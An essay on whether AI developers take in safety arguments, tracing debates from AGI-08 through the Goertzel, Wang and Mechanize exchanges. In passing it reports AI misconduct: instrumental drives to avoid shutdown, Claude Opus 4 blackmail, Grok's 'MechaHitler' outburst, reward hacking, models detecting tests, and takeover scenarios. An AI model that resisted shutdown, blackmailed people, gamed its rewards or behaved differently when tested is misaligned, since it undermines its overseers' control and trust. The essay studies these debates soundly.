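# Whether AI developers absorbed in capability work will listen to safety arguments, and what follows for outreach

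## The question and how it arose

For about twenty years, people who expect advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to be dangerous have disagreed about whether the people building it will listen to them. For example, a researcher might be a few weeks from a result that will let an AI system do more than earlier systems could when a colleague tells her that this kind of work may endanger everyone if it keeps succeeding. The disagreement is about whether she will take in the warning, whether she will believe it if she does, and whether believing it will change what she does.

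The answers affect where people who want to warn developers should put their effort. Developers here are the researchers and engineers who build AI systems or the methods behind them. Outreach, which means deliberately bringing such warnings to developers through conversation, reading, talks or campaigns, takes time and can use up goodwill. A better essay could be one of the easiest ways to reach developers if they have simply never heard a version of the warnings they respect, but it will not help much if they cannot take the warnings in while they are busy making systems more capable.

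### Attending, believing and acting

A researcher attends to a safety argument if she understands what it claims and what it depends on. Having heard that some people worry about robots taking over is not enough. She believes the argument if she gives its conclusion real weight when she thinks about the future. Belief comes in degrees, so someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% thinks it unlikely but still believes something alarming about her own job. She acts on the argument if it leads her to change her work, for example by dropping a project, moving to safety research, pressing for a delayed release or resigning. Joining a safety team for the pay does not count, because the argument did not cause the change.

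Getting developers to listen does little to guarantee that they will be convinced, or that those who are convinced will act. A developer can follow an argument closely and decide that a premise is false. She can also accept the conclusion and carry on because she thinks someone else would do the same work if she stopped, because she thinks the benefits justify the risk, or because nobody has told her what to do instead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a campaign contacts 100 developers, half of them listen, half of those are convinced, and one in ten of the convinced changes what she works on. The campaign would change the work of two or three people. If all 100 listened, that would rise to five. If only 50 listened but half of those convinced acted, it would rise to about twelve.

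People also skip steps. Some take the conclusion on trust from colleagues they admire, and some sign letters for reasons that have little to do with catastrophe. So evidence about one step is weak evidence about the others. We learn little about what developers work on from a survey in which they report concern, and may learn little about what they expect to happen from their signatures on a letter.

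### The basic safety argument

A safety argument here means an argument that advanced AI could cause catastrophe and that developers should therefore change what they do. The most common one is roughly this. Developers are trying to build systems that pursue goals across many situations, and such systems may in time do this better than people can. The methods for alignment, which means making a system pursue what its designers or users intend, are imperfect, so a very capable system may end up with different goals. It may then have reason to get in people's way, because agents with very different goals will tend to seek the same means, such as resources and not being switched off. This claim is known as instrumental convergence. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made an early version of it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), arguing that giving a system a harmless goal does not make the system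 harmless, and that intelligent systems will need careful design to avoid doing damage. A capable enough system could therefore come into conflict with people, and win, without anyone having built hostility into it. The conclusion is that developers should work out how to make such systems safe before they make them much more capable.

### Early encounters

Few people pressed this argument in the 2000s. The best known was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) and coined the term "Friendly AI" for a system that reliably acts on human values. He and his supporters talked about saving the world, and meant it literally. Few people were also trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broad abilities like those of the human mind. Most AI researchers worked on narrower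 problems and regarded neither group as central to the field.

The two groups met in Memphis in March 2008 at AGI-08, the first conference on AGI. Omohundro presented his argument to the builders there on 3 March, according to *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). Another speaker, Hugo de Garis, built what he called artificial brains and predicted a war over whether to build machines far above human intelligence. Later that month, Omohundro told another audience that de Garis had asked for a show of hands from those who would still go "full speed ahead" if AGI had a high likelihood of causing human extinction (Omohundro, 2009, *AI and the Future of Human Morality*). Omohundro recalled that he had expected no hands, but about half the audience raised theirs. He concluded that AI researchers needed a much greater awareness of morality.

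This anecdote still circulates among people worried about AI, but nobody appears to have counted the hands, and the size of the audience is unclear. The organisers reported in *The First Conference on Artificial General Intelligence* (2008) that more than 130 people attended the conference and more than 60 attended the workshop that followed. The AGI-08 workshop programme includes de Garis's talk. Depending on which figure is closer to the size of his audience, half the room could have been about thirty people or about sixty-five.

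The wording matters more. In *The Artilect War*, de Garis says he usually asked audiences whether humanity should build these machines despite the risk that they "might decide" to wipe it out, which is much milder than a high likelihood that they would. By his account, the vote usually fell between 60/40 and 40/60, and most people were ambivalent, as he was. De Garis may have asked a stronger version of the question in Memphis, or Omohundro may have remembered it as stronger than it was.

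Even taken at face value, the vote doesn't show whether developers pay attention to warnings or believe them. As Omohundro remembered it, the question was only about what people would do if they supposed extinction was likely. Those who raised their hands may have cared more about creating a greater intelligence than about human survival, or may have thought that stopping was impossible. De Garis lists both reasons among the arguments for building, along with economic and military momentum. Raising a hand at a provocative talk has no consequences, so it is a poor guide to what the same people would do if they came to think the danger was real.

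De Garis himself is a better example of belief without a change of work. In a draft of his book on the subject, he introduces himself as the head of a group that builds artificial brains, writes that he fears for the future because of his work, and anticipates being asked why he does not stop. He was partly afraid of a human war over the machines, so his worry is not quite the basic safety argument. By early 2008 he was still working on artificial brains, directing a four-year project in China to build one from 15,000 evolved neural-network modules.

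Three years later, in May 2011, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was trying to decide what to make of the Singularity Institute. He spoke by phone to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who put the chance of death from an AGI disaster in double digits. Tallinn said he had found from talking to AI developers that they "aren't necessarily aware of these issues" (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011, *Phone conversation, 5/10/11*, edited transcript). He also quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, urging other developers to listen to Yudkowsky even if it annoyed them to admit that he was right. So at least one developer at a large company had heard the argument and accepted a good part of it.

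Dario Amodei, who would later co-found the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and was unconvinced. Tallinn had compared the situation to defusing a bomb. Amodei replied that there might be no bomb, or one that looked very different from what anyone imagined, and that the steps meant to defuse it might be the ones most likely to set it off. He had plainly paid attention to the argument, but he found the framework of friendly and unfriendly AI so vague that he thought it would most likely not apply to what actually happened. Whether it would apply was hard to settle in 2011, when nobody had relevant systems to look at.

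The two sides' fullest early exchange was an April 2012 correspondence between Luke Muehlhauser, then executive director of the Singularity Institute, and Pei Wang, an AGI researcher at Temple University and chief executive editor of the field's journal. Muehlhauser had recommended that the world speed up research on AI safety and slow down capability work, meaning research and engineering intended to make AI systems able to do more. In Muehlhauser and Wang (2012), *Muehlhauser-Wang Dialogue*, Wang called this recommendation wrong. He also said the AGI community had ignored Yudkowsky's Friendly AI approach because "people have not bothered to criticize it".

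Wang's own objections came from his theory of intelligence, which defines intelligence as the ability to adapt when knowledge and resources are insufficient. Such a system changes its goals as it gains experience, so the goals its designers give it might not keep guiding its behavior. Its safety would depend mainly on how people educated it, much as with a child, and no parent can be required to produce a "safe baby". He therefore thought that nobody could work out how to make AGI safe before knowing how to build it, because a theory of how to educate such a system requires knowing how it works. He added that nobody had the evidence to ask others to slow their research down.

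Muehlhauser answered that his definition of AGI also covered Wang's adaptive systems. He argued that experience may change how a system pursues its goals, but that an advanced system has a reason to protect its final goals from change, since it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them later. He also pointed to open problems that did not require a working AGI, such as finding out what people want, and complained that almost all the field's resources were going into capability.

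Much of this depends on whether an adaptive system would keep its final goals. If it would, instrumental convergence would apply to Wang's systems; otherwise, designing the right goals in advance gives less protection than the Institute hoped. In the comments below the dialogue, a reader pointed out a gap in Wang's position. If nobody can guarantee that an AGI will be safe, that counts against some kinds of safety research but doesn't justify pressing on with capability work. The same reader objected to Muehlhauser's manner, calling his in-group jargon alienating and potentially condescending.

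The dialogue gives some support both to the view that developers ignore safety arguments and to the view that they reject them. Wang spent nearly two weeks on the exchange and gave reasons that came out of his research. He called the safety of AGI an important issue, so he was reporting that the field ignored one group's approach to it, not the subject itself. Yet he also wrote that he could not get access to a key paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and guessed at what it assumed, and that he had no time to review another paper in detail before explaining why he disagreed with it. Most busy researchers probably give the same partial attention to work outside their own programme. Wang ended the exchange by writing that both sides had made their beliefs clear, and that trying to convince each other at that point would be an inefficient use of their time.

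### Three public turning points

In January 2015 the argument reached the mainstream of the field in a mild form. An open letter from the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), called for research on making AI robust and beneficial as well as more capable. It has gathered more than 11,000 signatures. In *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), the Cambridge research centre CSER listed among the first signatories the AI professor Stuart Russell, Microsoft's research director Eric Horvitz and all three co-founders of the AI company DeepMind, alongside Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. Another signatory, the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, wrote in *Artificial intelligence* (2015) that he saw no big split between people working on AI and people working on its safety. He also wrote that the letter's request made sense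 even for people who did not worry about superintelligence or existential risk. That broad appeal helps explain how so many developers could sign, but it also makes their signatures weak evidence that they believed the basic safety argument.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. This was harder to sign without believing that the risk was serious. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Amodei, who had been a doubter in 2011, also signed. But the statement did not ask signatories to change their work, and the companies kept developing more capable AI.

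In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

Observers have drawn four different conclusions about developers from this history. Some think developers are so absorbed in capability work that they give little attention to considerations that compete with it. Others think developers have weighed the safety arguments and rejected them, as Wang did and as his fellow AGI researcher Ben Goertzel did in a published reply to the Singularity Institute. A more hopeful group thinks developers will listen to safety arguments made in the terms of their own field, with the kind of evidence they already respect. And some believe developers' views hardly matter, because the decisions depend on their employers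 and on competitive pressure, meaning the loss a company or country expects if it slows down while its rivals do not.

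## The case that absorbed developers will not take the arguments in

The most pessimistic view about outreach is that many developers will never give safety arguments a proper hearing, because of how people's minds work when they are trying to achieve something difficult. This absorption view comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. People can attend to only a few things at a time.
2. While people pursue a demanding goal, they tend to suppress considerations that compete with it.
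3. Capability work is a demanding goal of this kind.
4. Safety arguments reach developers as competitors to that goal.
5. So developers who are absorbed in capability work will mostly pass safety arguments over.

The claim is that developers absorbed in capability work don't pay enough attention to safety arguments to take them in. It doesn't imply that they are callous or have found a flaw in the arguments. If the claim is right, these developers should have little to say about safety arguments beyond vague remarks, and they should be more receptive between projects than during one.

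### Limited attention over a long career

Developers have limited attention, but that limit may not matter over a whole career. A developer who works 2,400 hours a year could probably read the main safety arguments and several replies to them in ten hours, less than half a percent of one year's work. If she still hasn't done so after a decade, a shortage of attention can't be the whole explanation.

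The best answer is that the developer faces the choice every week. A paper deadline or a training run will suffer if she neglects it, while the safety argument can wait. Putting it off may be reasonable every time, but she never gets to it. As a small example, Pei Wang had no time for one of the relevant papers in 2012. Some AI researchers have since told interviewers that they had other research priorities.

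This answer makes the view less bleak, though. A developer who has put off thinking about an argument can still consider it when someone gives her a good reason to, or when she has a free afternoon.

### What a goal does to its rivals

Psychologists call the suppression of competing goals "goal shielding". The standard source is *Forgetting all else* (Shah, Friedman and Kruglanski, 2002), which reports six studies. The basic method was to bring one of a participant's goals to mind, for example with a word flashed too briefly to notice, then time how quickly the participant recognised words connected with other goals. Recognition was slower when people were committed to the first goal. The effect was larger in people who were more committed, were more tenacious about their goals, or disliked leaving questions open.

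Shielding was also stronger when the other goal served the same overall purpose as the first, and weaker when pursuing the other goal would help with the first. Many developers say they build AI to make the world better. Safety research is another way of serving that purpose, so these results suggest that such developers would shut it out more firmly than a goal unrelated to that purpose. A safety method that also made their models work better should meet less resistance.

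Other experiments had similar results. *The Quest for Multifinality in Goal Pursuit*, a 2007 dissertation by Köpetz that Kruglanski supervised, found that strong commitment to a main goal inhibited an alternative one. *Shielding Intentions from Distraction*, by Veling and van Knippenberg, a separate Dutch group, reported that merely forming an intention leads people to inhibit distracting stimuli. Fujita, Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2007) ran three experiments in which unrelated words appeared at random during a computer task. People in the mindset of weighing up a goal later remembered those words better than people in the mindset of carrying one out.

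The evidence gives fair support to the idea that committed people take in less of what lies outside their goal, at least over short periods. But some of it comes from the same small circle of researchers, and experiments from those years that used unnoticed cues to change people's behavior have often failed to replicate. Recognition time is a more reliable measure than behavior, but it is less relevant here, because taking a fraction of a second longer to recognize a word is very different from spending fifteen years without asking whether your work is dangerous.

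Shielding may also be incomplete, because people keep some watch on their surroundings while they work. If they shut out everything irrelevant to the task, they would miss things they badly needed to know. Someone engrossed in writing a talk will still notice smoke, and if a warning about human extinction is like smoke, it should get through too. Defenders of the absorption view can answer, though with less force than in 2008, that the two are not much alike. Smoke is in the room and calls for action in the next minute, while safety arguments are abstract, usually come from outside the project, and for a long time concerned systems that did not exist.

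Asking committed people to consider the other side may not help much either. In the first study in *Pre- versus postdecisional deliberation and goal commitment* (Nenkov and Gollwitzer, 2012), 58 undergraduates each named a personal goal and listed the good and bad consequences of pursuing it and of not pursuing it. About half had already decided on their goal, and the rest were still undecided. After the exercise, commitment on a seven-point scale had risen from 6.1 to 6.6 among the students who had decided and fallen from 5.7 to 5.2 among the undecided.

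A second study, with 118 students, found the same pattern and part of the reason for it. Students who had decided on their goal rated the drawbacks of pursuing it about as likely as undecided students did (66% and 65%), but they rated the benefits as more likely (80%, against 64%).

This fits poorly with the absorption view, because these students did pay attention to the drawbacks. They wrote them down, rated them as fairly likely and ended up more committed to their goals than before. If developers behave the same way, persuading them to consider safety arguments could make them more committed to capability work. But the comparison is loose, because the students thought up the drawbacks themselves and so learned nothing new, and their goals, such as finding a part-time job, rarely put anyone in danger.

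### Hurry and the man in the doorway

*From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973) reports the best-known experiment on preoccupation and moral attention. Students from Princeton Theological Seminary prepared a short talk, either on the parable of the Good Samaritan or on jobs for seminary graduates. An assistant then sent each student to another building, telling some that they were late, some that the people there were ready for them, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned.

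Of the 40 students, 16 offered some help, counting those who only told someone else about the man. The share was 63% among students with time to spare, 45% in the middle group and 10% among those who thought they were late. On several occasions a student about to speak on the Good Samaritan stepped over the man.

Afterwards, almost all the hurried students mentioned the man as someone who, on reflection, might have needed help, but many seem not to have realized this when they were near him. Darley and Batson compared this to what the psychologist Edward Tolman called a "narrowing of the cognitive map". Other students apparently decided not to stop, and arrived looking anxious. Darley and Batson attributed their behavior to conflict rather than callousness, because they were hurrying for an experimenter who was depending on them.

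A developer may have heard about AI risk many times without realizing that it bears on a decision of her own. Or she may realize that it does, and carry on because her team needs the results by Friday. The absorption view is about the first developer, who never sees a decision to make. Some philosophers have defended the hurried students as being more like the second, suggesting that they may have reasonably weighed punctuality and professional duty against checking on a stranger. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* entry replies that some of them failed to notice the man, which is hard to describe as weighing anything. The percentages combine students who didn't see a need with those who saw one and walked on, so nobody can say how many there were of each.

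The groups were also small. The percentages represent 5 of 8 unhurried students, 10 of 22 in the middle group and 1 of 10 hurried ones. If two more hurried students had helped, their share would have been 30%. *Good Samaritans in experiments*, an online critique, objects that Darley and Batson found that the topic of the talk made no statistically significant difference, then wrote as if it had made none. Of the 19 students who had prepared to speak on the Good Samaritan, 10 helped, compared with 6 of the other 21. That is nearly twice the rate, though the study was too small to rule out chance. The topic matters about as much for outreach as the hurry does, because a safety argument is also meant to put a duty into someone's mind before it applies.

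Later evidence on time pressure is mixed. Zha, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of time pressure and ego depletion*, tested 153 children aged four to six. The children heard either that their ride was leaving in ten seconds or that they had plenty of time, and then an experimenter knocked over a box of crayons. Hurried children helped less at every age. On a scale from 0 to 1, hurried four-year-olds averaged 0.34 and unhurried ones 0.60, while the six-year-olds averaged 0.58 and 0.81. But Zha and colleagues note that studies of adults conflict, with time pressure making people more cooperative in some and more selfish in others.

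Participants in *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making* even chose to help more often in moral dilemmas when they had less time. The results may differ from those in the alley because people given a dilemma are told about the problem, so time pressure can affect only what they decide. In the alley, hurry could also keep students from noticing that there was anything to decide. The experiment with children doesn't fit this explanation well, since the crayons fell in plain view.

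None of these experiments lasted more than minutes. The seminary students had one chance, during a short walk, whereas a developer can go home and think. Hurry might well explain why she ignores a warning in the week before a release. But if she stays silent for ten years, either she is nearly always in a hurry or something else keeps her silent when she isn't. Outreach groups could easily test the short-term effect by sending the same essay to some developers in the week before a big conference deadline and to others in the week after.

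### What people have said about their own absorption

For longer periods, the main evidence is what people have said about themselves, and the most quoted examples come from the Manhattan Project. Many of its scientists joined because they feared Germany would build an atomic bomb first. By late 1944, Germany was close to defeat. CERN Courier describes a rush to assemble the bombs at the Los Alamos laboratory, and says it is remarkable that few people there questioned whether to continue.

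The physicist Richard Feynman was one of those who went on. He gave a clear description of absorption in a BBC interview broadcast in 1981. He said he had joined because of the German threat, and that everyone had then worked very hard to make the project succeed. When Germany was defeated, it did not occur to him to reconsider. "I simply didn't think, okay?" he said, and he called this immoral.

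Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the project in December 1944, gave a more varied picture of his colleagues in a 1985 essay in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The reason he heard most often for staying was scientific curiosity. People wanted to find out whether the calculations were right and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Others thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some agreed that the work should stop but feared for their careers. Rotblat believed that most had no moral scruples about the project and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

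Only the curious scientists seem to have been absorbed, and even they had noticed the question and put it off. Secrecy is also part of the explanation. According to IEER's *always the target*, the laboratory's official historian, David Hawkins, said the scientists had no idea that planners had discussed Germany as a first target and apparently rejected it as early as May 1943. After Rotblat announced that he was leaving, he was not allowed to discuss it with his colleagues. Scientists can hardly be blamed for passing over an argument that nobody was allowed to make to them, but AI developers don't have this excuse because safety arguments are public.

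Scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, which had finished its main work earlier, did organise. In June 1945 a committee chaired by the physicist James Franck argued against a surprise atomic attack on Japan, and in July Leo Szilard collected about 70 signatures for a petition to the president. This fits the absorption view, since the Chicago scientists had more time. But Chicago also had Szilard, an unusually persistent campaigner, so we can't attribute the difference to workload alone.

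The phrase people most often quote about this comes from J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed Los Alamos. He told a government security hearing in 1954 that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it, and argue about what to do with it only once you have succeeded. He was explaining why opposition to the hydrogen bomb had faded, though people often take the remark to be about the atomic bomb, and he did say it had been the same with that. In 1949 he had chaired a committee that advised against a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, partly on moral grounds. Then in 1951 Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a design that would work.

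So Oppenheimer had attended to the moral argument, and had put it to the government himself. He described people setting aside an argument they already understood because an idea was attractive, which is a different failure from not taking the argument in. He also had a motive for describing it this way. His opposition to the hydrogen bomb was one reason his loyalty was in question, and presenting his earlier doubts as largely technical helped him.

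Two accounts come from the AI field itself. In a series of 2008 blog posts, Eliezer Yudkowsky described how, as a teenager in the 1990s, he had set out to build a superintelligence as fast as possible. He didn't worry about its goals because he assumed that anything intelligent enough would work out what was right and do it. Around 2000 he began to work on how to give an AI system a morality, although he still thought his old view was correct. By his account, his reasons for starting hardly mattered. The important change was that he was now spending his working time on the question instead of finding reasons not to. Over the next few years he found one flaw after another in his old view.

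This supports the idea that arguments take hold only when people spend substantial time on them. But Yudkowsky stopped thinking about the matter because a short, mistaken argument made further thought look unnecessary, not because he was too busy.

In an August 2023 essay on the psychology of AI researchers who confront catastrophic risks, Yoshua Bengio tried to explain why he had avoided facing those risks for so long. He had encountered the arguments years earlier but had expected human-level AI to be decades away or more. He also wrote that it is hard for researchers to accept that work they are proud of could do great harm. That difficulty sounds more like protecting one's self-image than being too absorbed in work to notice the arguments.

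All these accounts are retrospective. Feynman was describing his state of mind from 36 years earlier, and only ten weeks passed between Germany's surrender and the first bomb test. His wife was dying of tuberculosis for much of that time, which may have left him little attention for anything else.

Most of these accounts also come from people who changed their minds. Someone who decides he was wrong has to explain why he didn't see it sooner, and it can be easier to live with never having thought about the question than with having got it wrong after thinking about it. Developers who have considered safety arguments and still reject them don't write essays about having been absorbed, and those who are absorbed now can't report it. The testimony is good evidence that very able people can go for months or years without examining what they are doing, but it is almost no evidence of how common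 this is.

### Whether safety arguments compete with the work

The absorption view also depends on safety arguments competing with capability work. An argument for stopping plainly competes with that work, but an argument for making sure a system does what its developer intended may not. The 2015 open letter called for safety research alongside capability work, and thousands of people signed it. A defender of the absorption view could reply that the letter got attention by leaving out whatever competed with its readers' work.

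Other developers consider safety arguments irrelevant to their work because they regard the whole subject as somebody else's job. Baum (2018) describes them in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, where he divides people by their reasons for building AI. "Intellectualists" think AI should be developed for its intellectual merit, while "societalists" think it should be developed for its effects on society. Baum wanted this division to replace the quarrel between people who worry about present-day AI and people who worry about future AI, and he finds intellectualists on both sides. Some work on narrow practical systems, and others pursue human-level AI, which Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, called "the grand dream of artificial intelligence".

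In Baum's account, intellectualists see their role as advancing the science and technology of AI, and research incentives encourage this view. The US National Science Foundation judges proposals on both intellectual merit and broader impacts, but intellectual merit wins grants and places in top journals. A researcher with this outlook might not read safety papers even when she has time, because she sees them as outside her role. A lighter schedule wouldn't change that, so Baum's proposals start with the social norms of the field. He based his account on reading and on his dealings with the people involved, not on a survey, and he adds that many AI researchers do attend to social issues.

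Baum's distinction and the goal-shielding experiments lead to different conclusions about whom to approach. On Baum's account, societalists should be easier to reach because they already see the effects of AI as their concern. The experiments suggest that societalists might shut out safety research more firmly than other developers would, because it is another route to the same goal. Baum's account is probably the better guide, since a person who cares about the effects of her work at least has a reason to start reading, and the experiments measured reactions over only a second or so.

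The online essay *Reshaping the AI Industry* supports outreach to developers, but it asserts that most of them have heard of AI risk and rejected it, for various reasons, so telling them things they already know will achieve little. If most developers have rejected the arguments rather than overlooked them, the absorption view is wrong about most of the people it is meant to describe.

Defenders of this view can fairly point out that people can know about AI risk without having attended to the arguments. But if every unconvinced developer is assumed not to have really listened, no evidence could count against the view. Its defenders therefore need to say in advance what would count as listening. A reasonable standard is that a developer has listened if she can state the argument in a form its supporters would accept and say which step she rejects. Wang came close to meeting this standard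 in 2012.

The argument is therefore strongest in a fairly narrow case, when someone tries to persuade a developer to drop a demanding project she is in the middle of. It is weaker for someone choosing her first job, and for a developer who is given a warning along with something useful to her project.

### Money, status and identity

A developer who says nothing about safety may be absorbed in her work, but she may also own shares in her employer, fear looking foolish, or have built her identity around the work. These explanations can look identical from outside. Baum quotes the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson on researchers who avoided advanced future AI because they did not want to risk losing "our respectability", which is a worry about status. *Reshaping the AI Industry* lists good pay, career advancement and contact with influential people among the motives that outreach could appeal to openly.

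These explanations predict different things. If absorption is the cause, developers should become more receptive between projects. If money is the cause, developers who hold shares should stay quiet between projects too, and people who leave with no financial stake should speak more freely. If status is the cause, a few admired colleagues could quickly change attitudes by speaking up, as Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton did in 2023. If a threat to identity is the cause, developers should react with irritation more than blankness, because a person has to take in much of an argument before she can resent it.

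The causes probably reinforce each other. High pay and the respect of colleagues both make people more committed to their work, and in the experiments commitment strengthened shielding. So even real absorption may result partly from money and status, which a lull between projects won't change.

People who work on safety face a similar suspicion. The online post *I find it hard to trust that AI safety people really...* argues that many safety researchers have a background in machine learning and enjoy it, and that they often come to believe more machine learning research is the best way to make AI safe. Much of this research makes AI systems more capable, and a pause in AI development would end it, so the post asks whether researchers who oppose a pause have ethical reasons or are protecting their careers. It treats money as a separate problem, since many safety researchers work or have worked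 at AI companies and stand to profit as capabilities advance.

A researcher at Google DeepMind replied that reducing existential risk was a primary motive for many safety researchers there and at similar companies. Many had entered the field because the arguments convinced them, and they often raised concerns that their team's work was not focused enough on the risk. The researcher added that people who only wanted enjoyable machine learning work could find it in many other places, but accepted that the conflicts of interest seemed real.

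This answers the charge of insincerity better than the charge of absorption. A researcher can care a great deal about extinction and still have picked the way of reducing the risk that she most enjoys, without noticing that she was choosing. Her commitment to safety research could then keep her from considering a pause, much as a commitment to capability work might keep someone else from considering safety. The effect might even be stronger for her, if Shah and colleagues are right that people shut out a goal more firmly when it serves the same purpose as the one they are pursuing.

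## The case that developers have weighed the arguments and rejected them

Some developers have looked closely at the safety arguments, can say which premises they doubt, and keep building because they find the arguments weak. They then stop engaging with the arguments, much as physicists don't study every new design for a perpetual motion machine, and their silence can look like inattention. If most developers are like this, only new evidence or a better argument for the premises they doubt is likely to change their minds.

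Developers who publish their reasons for rejecting safety arguments are unusual, so their essays can't show how common it is for developers to weigh the arguments before rejecting them. Interviews and surveys that count objections are better evidence of this, but the essays do show how good the reasons can be.

### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

In 2008, the Singularity Institute helped fund OpenCog, Ben Goertzel's open-source project to build an AGI, and for a time he held the title of the Institute's director of research. He had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject. He wrote his essay after supporters of the Institute filled the comments on his blog with warnings that his work would kill everybody.

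Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, objected to the claim that building advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He could find no clear argument for this anywhere, so he assembled one himself. In the full essay, which the think tank IEET republished, it has four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
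2. Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values could soon lose its respect for them.
3. Once an AGI is intelligent enough, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, meaning that it improves itself so fast that people have little hope of stopping it.
4. A hard takeoff from anything but a provably safe design will very probably produce a system that doesn't respect people's right to exist.

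Goertzel agreed that the argument makes sense if you accept the premises. He found the claim about random minds reasonably plausible, but he thought human values were fairly robust, since they have kept changing throughout history. He considered a hard takeoff possible, but very unlikely before some system had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person, and he expected gradual progress up to that point. He had no strong sense of how such a takeoff would turn out for people, and thought researchers would learn what the outcome depended on by experimenting with early systems.

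He also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof would rely on today's physics and a precise definition of safety that nobody has, and he suspected that any system with realistic computing power would have to be somewhat unpredictable. He proposed building simple AGIs, such as artificial toddlers and robot maids, and studying their ethics as well as their thinking. Humanity could then decide whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to guard against dangerous technologies.

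Goertzel accepted that AGI could wipe out humanity in the worst case, but he disputed that this was highly likely. He thought delaying AGI would also cause deaths, because AGI could help cure diseases.

The Institute replied in 2012, in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1*. Muehlhauser said he shared the complaint about the missing write-up, and pointed to two papers he had co-written and a forthcoming book by Nick Bostrom. Goertzel agreed with most of one paper, including its claim that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything people value, but said it didn't argue for the Scary Idea. An Institute staff member had promised him a rigorous argument but never sent it, and he suspected none existed.

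They also disagreed about whether a superintelligence would keep its original goal. Muehlhauser imagined one whose goal was to reshape every molecule into Mickey Mouse, and he thought it would keep that goal for the reasons Omohundro had given. Goertzel had a "strong intuition" that real intelligent systems would drift away from anything so stupid, though he admitted he had no rigorous argument for this. He thought Omohundro's reasoning worked for a population of AIs competing for resources but could fail in other cases.

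Bostrom's *Superintelligence* made the case at book length in 2014, so the complaint about the missing write-up is out of date, though the dispute about likelihood continues. Goertzel's point about robust values doesn't address the larger worry that developers will fail to give a system human values in the first place. His own description of human values as nebulous and ever-shifting supports that worry. Since 2010, AI has advanced through many systems of increasing ability, and researchers have studied them much as he hoped. That fits the gradual path he expected, but he thought any hard takeoff would come only after human-level AGI, so progress so far is little evidence of what happens then. The collective decision at the end of his plan hasn't happened.

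### An answer from people building AI

Fifteen years later, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, whose critics say their work will destroy the world, wrote their own reply, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025). They responded to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares, because they thought it came closest to a standard statement of the case. The book argues that AI systems trained with anything like current methods will have preferences very different from ours, and that once they are more powerful than people, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences.

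Barnett and colleagues attack three parts of this:

- **Alien drives.** An online appendix to the book lists six kinds of bad behavior as evidence that AI systems have alien drives. They include blackmail by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4, and xAI's chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and colleagues answer that these are human vices, and rare ones.
- **The comparison with evolution.** Yudkowsky and Soares argue that nobody could have predicted from natural selection that people would love ice cream, and that the results of training are just as hard to predict. Barnett and colleagues reply that evolution can only act on the genome, which holds very little of what is in a brain, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks, adjusts every connection directly. They think it is more like learning within a lifetime. Someone who grows up where everyone thinks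 it immoral to lend money at interest will very probably think so too.
- **Only one try.** Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers must solve alignment before any system can defeat humanity, because they will get no second chance. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AIs can sometimes resist control but can't take over. They compare this to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut off but can't conquer the world. Developers can find and fix problems during that period, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

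S.K., a user of the forum LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded, answered the essay almost line by line. S.K. argued that the fixation on spirals in OpenAI's model GPT-4o was an alien drive, and that Grok's outburst came from an employee's instruction not to avoid politically incorrect claims, without any user trying to trick it. According to S.K., current models aren't capable of taking over, so the absence of plots proves little. The leading models also probably detect when someone is testing them, which makes it harder to find and fix problems.

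A superhuman system with human vices would still be dangerous, as S.K. argues with the example of Nazi Germany, so whether the drives are alien matters less than this exchange suggests. The "human drives" theory is also hard to refute, because models learn from human writing and almost anything they do will resemble something a person has done.

Barnett and colleagues have the stronger argument about evolution, since training gives developers much finer control than a genome allows. But they also list reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in how its work is scored, among the most plausible future risks. A system that does this has learned what its training rewarded rather than what its developers wanted. The "one try" question is still open. Gradual progress gives developers more chances to learn, but some system will be the first that could win a conflict with humanity, and the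 lessons from weaker systems will have to apply to it.

### LeCun's objections

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist and now head of the company AMI Labs, shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who both warn of catastrophe. Bengio was still giving that warning in November 2026, in CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. LeCun's disagreement with them is hard to attribute to a lack of expertise or exposure to the arguments.

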